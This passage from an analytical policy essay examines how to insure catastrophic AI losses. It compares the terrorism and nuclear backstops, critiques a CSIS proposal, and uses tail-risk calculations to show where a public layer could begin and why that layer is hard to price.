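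The US terrorism programme, which Congress created in 2002, has no industry layer of that kind. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government pays 80 per cent of losses above the deductible, and total payments stop at $100 billion a year. An insurer with $2 billion of such premiums and $1 billion of terrorism losses would pay the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $600 million, or $520 million, and the government would pay the other $480 million.

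Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, though the government can recover some of its costs later through surcharges on policies. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear model, which leaves more of the loss with the industry that causes it.

### The CSIS proposal for AI

CSIS made a similar choice in September 2026, when it proposed a federal backstop for correlated AI losses. A private layer of roughly $500 million would pay first, followed by an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions and then by the federal government. CSIS credits these amounts to Trout and colleagues. But in their report, $500 million is the size of the first layer of nuclear cover, the low tens of billions is where private capacity comes under strain, and the proportions in the diagram of an AI scheme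 are only illustrative. CSIS seems to have borrowed the numbers rather than calculated them, and it says the precise figures matter less than the order in which the layers pay.

The nuclear model also only partly fits AI. Reactors are in known locations under one regulator, and an accident happens at one site, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no shared regulator. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be and which official certifies the event. It cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who fought for years over whether a "war" exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack.

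CSIS would have Congress prepare the scheme but wait for better loss data before putting it into effect. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a private AI insurance market to develop as cyber insurance did, and note that existing policies already pay some AI claims. CSIS answers this objection by saying that an unnecessary backstop would never trigger and so would cost nothing. But if the terrorism programme has made policyholders or insurers less careful, an AI backstop could do so too, even in years when it pays nothing.

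Some private alternatives could fill part of the gap. Frontier developers could form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators have done. Investors could also buy *catastrophe bonds*, which pay high interest but lose their value if a defined disaster occurs. A trust holds the bond's full value, so the capital behind it is always the full limit rather than the smaller expected shortfall. At a 10 per cent return above what the trust earns, $1 billion of cover would cost about $100 million a year, however light the tail of the loss distribution. Such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. Leung and colleagues add that none exists for AI because nobody has agreed on a measurable trigger that tracks the insured loss.

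### Where a public layer could start

Worst-case expected shortfall can help calculate the limit on private cover, replacing borrowed figures. Suppose insurers are together willing to commit $10 billion of capital to AI catastrophes. They pay each year's losses up to some amount A, and the government pays the rest. The private layer's worst-case expected shortfall rises with A, so the highest A that insurers can support is the one at which it reaches $10 billion.

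For example, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that total AI losses exceed $1 billion, and that the tail index above that amount is γ = 1. At β = 0.01, VaR is $2 billion. For any A above that, in billions of dollars,

private ES = 2 + 2 × log(A/2).

This reaches 10 when A is about 109, so the public layer would start at $109 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other tails and frequencies. The heaviest tail, γ = 0.74, is Henderson and colleagues' estimate for cyber events.

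| Yearly chance of losses above $1 billion | γ = 2 | γ = 1 | γ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not needed | $8.1 trillion | $103 billion |
| 2% | Not needed | $109 billion | $22 billion |
| 4% | Not needed | $18 billion | $11 billion |

With γ = 2, expected shortfall stays below $4 billion however high A is, so insurers could in principle pay everything. If legislators are sure of the 2 per cent but cannot rule out γ = 0.74, the public layer should start at $22 billion. If they also cannot rule out 4 per cent, it should start at $11 billion.

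These starting points are upper limits, because capital equal to expected shortfall does not cover the very worst years. At γ = 0.74 and 2 per cent, losses exceed $10 billion about once in 275 years, and insurers would then have to pay up to $12 billion more out of capital that supports their other policies. If they refused to take that risk, the public layer would have to start at about $10 billion. The range from $10 billion to $22 billion is still useful to a legislature, because a public layer that starts below it would replace available private capital with public money, and one that starts above it would leave some losses without a dependable payer.

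### Why the calculation cannot price that layer

The private layer has a finite worst case because it stops at A. The public layer begins at A and may have no upper limit, in which case its expected payment is infinite for any tail index of 1 or below.

A statutory cap keeps the government's expected payment finite, but the estimate still depends heavily on γ. If the government covers losses between $22 billion and $500 billion and the chance of exceeding $1 billion is 2 per cent, the expected payment is $0.9 million a year at γ = 2, $62 million at γ = 1 and $215 million at γ = 0.74. The highest estimate is nearly 250 times the lowest. A separate 1 in 10,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster would add $48 million to each estimate, and that chance could not be confirmed or ruled out from records of smaller losses.

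The capital loading, which makes up most of the price of a private policy, does little to help set a government's fee either. A government does not hold capital against a bad year, because it can borrow or raise taxes afterwards. Its fee therefore depends mainly on the expected loss, which is the hardest figure to estimate for this layer.

Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear scheme has earned the US government a modest profit. That doesn't show the fee was high enough, because a fee for covering a very rare disaster earns a profit in nearly every period without one. A government can still charge a fee, and it can also ask for safety measures and access to information. How much to charge is a political choice about who should pay for tail losses.

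### Are crude prices worth having?

Some people want insurance for AI mainly because premiums might make companies safer. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cyber-policy scholar Josephine Wolff are sceptical because they doubt that insurers can price the risk of a particular AI company. Their 2025 study, as summarised by CSIS, draws on cyber insurance, where insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks. If insurers could not reliably tell a secure network from an insecure one after two decades, they will probably find it harder to judge an AI system that changes every few months.

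CSIS accepts this history but draws a different lesson. Cyber insurers lacked shared incident data, common standards and an independent way to check what customers told them, and governments could help supply all three for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff partly agree, since they want regulators to require standard incident reports.

A second reply is that premiums can reduce harm even if insurers never learn to tell careful companies from careless ones. Trout distinguishes *level of care*, such as how cautiously someone drives, from *level of activity*, such as how many miles they drive. Care is often harder for an insurer to judge. But an insurer that knows only how many tasks an AI agent performs can still charge for each one, so the company pays more when its agent does more.

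Suppose a small company earns 3 cents on each task its agent performs and causes 5 cents of expected harm to others. The company has few assets, so it ignores the harm. If it has to buy insurance at 4 cents a task, it stops, even though the insurer has underestimated the harm by a fifth. At 2 cents a task, it would continue. A rough price is good enough when the insurer's error is smaller than the gap between what the activity earns and the harm it does.

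The 4-cent charge would also stop a careful rival whose agent causes only 1 cent of harm per task, even though its work was worth doing. A flat annual premium would avoid charging for each extra task, but it would give neither company a reason to do fewer tasks once it had paid. A company with few assets would not buy the policy unless the law required it.

There is good historical evidence that insurance can restrain activity. In 2012 the United States and its European allies barred insurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that cover, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. A lack of cover also froze construction and flying after September 2001, which did serious economic damage. These examples don't show what happens when cover is available but roughly priced. AIUC estimates that poor insurance for AI could cost the US economy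 $200 billion over ten years, but it sells the insurance in question and produced the estimate by adapting a forecasting model that it did not have in full.

Trout thinks insurance could reduce harm most for catastrophes that strike outsiders, because competition for customers does little to prevent them. His preferred policy would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual, and would bar them from relying on captives they alone own. But the case for rough prices is weakest for these losses. On the earlier policy covering losses from $10 million to $60 million, the highest plausible premium was about two and a half times the lowest, close enough for a charge on activity to do some good. For the public layer, the highest expected payment was nearly 250 times the lowest, so a premium could be too small to notice or large enough to shut down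 useful work.

A mutual could avoid part of this difficulty by collecting most of its money after a disaster, as the nuclear industry's second layer of insurance does. Its members would have to agree beforehand on how to divide the bill, but not on the probability of a disaster. If each developer's share rose with the use of its models, expecting to pay would discourage some risky activity, provided the developers expected to be solvent when the bill came due.
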